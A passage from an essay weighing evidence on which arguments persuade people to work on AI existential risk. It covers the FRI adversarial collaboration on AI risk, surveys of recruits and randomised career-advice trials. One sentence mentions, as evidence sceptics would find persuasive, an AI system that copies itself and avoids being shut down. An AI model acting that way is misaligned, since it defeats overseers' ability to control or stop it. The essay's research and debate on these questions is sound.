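Soares was both speaker and co-author, so he helped to analyse whether the audience had moved towards a conclusion that he argues for professionally. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and he and Kestin took two of the main questions almost word for word from other people's work, which limited their freedom to choose flattering ones. But analysts make many small decisions, such as how to turn ranges into averages, and somebody with no stake in the result would be better placed to make them.

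The main limitation for a recruiter is that nobody asked the 89 people what they planned to do next. Four were undergraduates, nine were graduate students, professional students or postdocs, and 13 had retired.

### Eight weeks of discussion

A much longer attempt to change minds had much less effect. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* summarises a project in which 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists.

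The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

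Each group's estimate moved towards the other's by a fifth of its starting value. But the concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times as high at the end. Some of the movement had nothing to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

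The sceptics and the concerned participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement doesn't seem to come from a failure to listen. They differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that they could learn much about the future from a chain of theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the thought that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

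The result is less discouraging than it looks for a recruiter who hopes to persuade well-informed people with arguments. The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, which left out everyone whom a good argument might have won over easily. Most of the sceptics were forecasters rather than students choosing a subject. They had made numerical predictions before, and a person with a considered estimate probably changes their view less than someone who has never formed one. The Harvard figures also suggest this.

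Some sceptics took the risk seriously despite their low estimates. One remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. The two groups' median estimates were 30 and 40 per cent for the chance of AI causing extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within a thousand years. Someone who wants a colleague to work on the problem may therefore be wasting time by arguing about the probability this century.

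Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what would change participants' minds by 2030. The sceptics were typically unpersuaded by theoretical arguments, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would sway them, such as an AI system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer to the best question of this kind that the project found would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Still, requests for concrete evidence come up often. Gates's interviewees wanted examples from current systems, the pilot's readers wanted empirical evidence, and Engagious' focus groups responded to an account of the Hugging Face attack. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again now that they have some real incidents to consider.

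### Asking people why they joined

Instead of sampling strangers, an organisation could ask people who already work in the field what persuaded them. In 2020, Open Philanthropy ran a long survey of people doing or interested in work that it considered important for the long-term future, and asked what had mattered in their path towards that work. On a smaller scale, Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety work, interviewed safety researchers about how they had got started. The closest match to the question is a survey of 70 people about arguments for AI risk and, in effect, what had converted them. The organisers of some AI safety events mention it in a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, and offered to share the results privately.

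Even a perfect survey of this kind can't show which argument works best, because it leaves out everyone who read an argument and didn't join. If 10,000 people heard the argument about future generations and 1,000 heard the one about their own families, the first could recruit more people even if it persuaded a smaller share of them.

| | Future generations | Family and friends |
|---|---|---|
| People who heard it | 10,000 | 1,000 |
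| People who joined | 100 (1%) | 30 (3%) |
| Share of the 130 recruits who credit it | 77% | 23% |

More than three quarters of the recruits credit the argument about future generations, although the other argument is three times as effective. The survey measured which argument the field used most. An organisation that acted on the survey would use that argument even more, and the next survey would seem to confirm the choice.

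Some of the 130 would also have joined without either argument. A student already looking for a way to do good might have read about existential risk eventually, whichever text she read first. Neither she nor the people surveying her can know what she would have done otherwise.

After five years among colleagues who repeat one justification, people may come to remember it as the reason they came. They may also prefer to credit an argument when the real reason was a friend or an available job. Their answers can also depend on who will read them. Open Philanthropy pays for much of the work in this field, and the survey's designers took advice from leaders of some of the organisations it covered. That probably improved the questions, but respondents who hoped for grants had some reason to be generous about those organisations.

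Nonlinear warns that its interviewees weren't a random sample and that survivorship bias could mislead readers. All of them had studied a scientific or technical subject, most commonly computer science or mathematics. This could mean that the work requires such a degree, or that people from other fields, such as philosophy and economics, hadn't been invited.

People's recollections of what persuaded them are more useful for finding arguments to test than for choosing among them. If several recruits mention a reason that no leaflet contains, it is worth writing up and testing. Faunalytics' *Planting Seeds* combines recollections with an experiment to study animal advocacy. In one study, people reported what they thought had led them to change their behaviour, which let the researchers cover more kinds of advocacy. In the second, the researchers compared many kinds of advocacy with a control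 condition and measured people's immediate behaviour and attitudes. Faunalytics relies on the second study for cause and effect, since people who already care about animals may seek out advocacy.

### Experiments on career decisions

No randomised experiment seems to have tested whether an argument about existential risk leads anyone to change career. The evidence about potential recruits consists of ratings, beliefs and what people say about themselves. For example, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys* reports that most of 61 respondents to a survey about an introductory AI safety course planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. It does not report how many of them applied for one or got one.

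The closest evidence comes from another cause, animal advocacy. Animal Advocacy Careers, a group that advises people who want to help animals through their work, ran two preregistered randomised trials. One tested advice calls of about an hour, similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. The other tested an online course of about nine weeks that ended with help in writing a career plan. The group followed participants over time and considered the results tentative evidence that both services had helped, but it couldn't draw firm conclusions because of difficulties with the method.

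These trials show that a careers service can randomise real applicants. But a call or a course combines arguments, information, encouragement and a deadline, any of which could cause a positive result, so the trials don't show which reason to give applicants.

They also show why such trials are rare. An organisation that exists to help people into a field is reluctant to turn away half of those who ask. For one of its services, Animal Advocacy Careers randomly assigned half the applicants to a control group that got nothing. It said it wouldn't do this again and that it was slightly disappointed by how few people most of its services had reached.

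Suppose that 5 per cent of applicants would move into existential risk work within a year without a call, and 10 per cent with one. Detecting that difference would take about 430 people in each group, which a large careers service could manage. The service could instead call everyone and vary only the opening argument, so that nobody goes without help, but the difference between two openings is likely to be much smaller. If 10 per cent move after one opening and 12 per cent after the other, the trial needs about 3,800 people in each group, which would take a service that makes 1,000 calls a year more than seven years.
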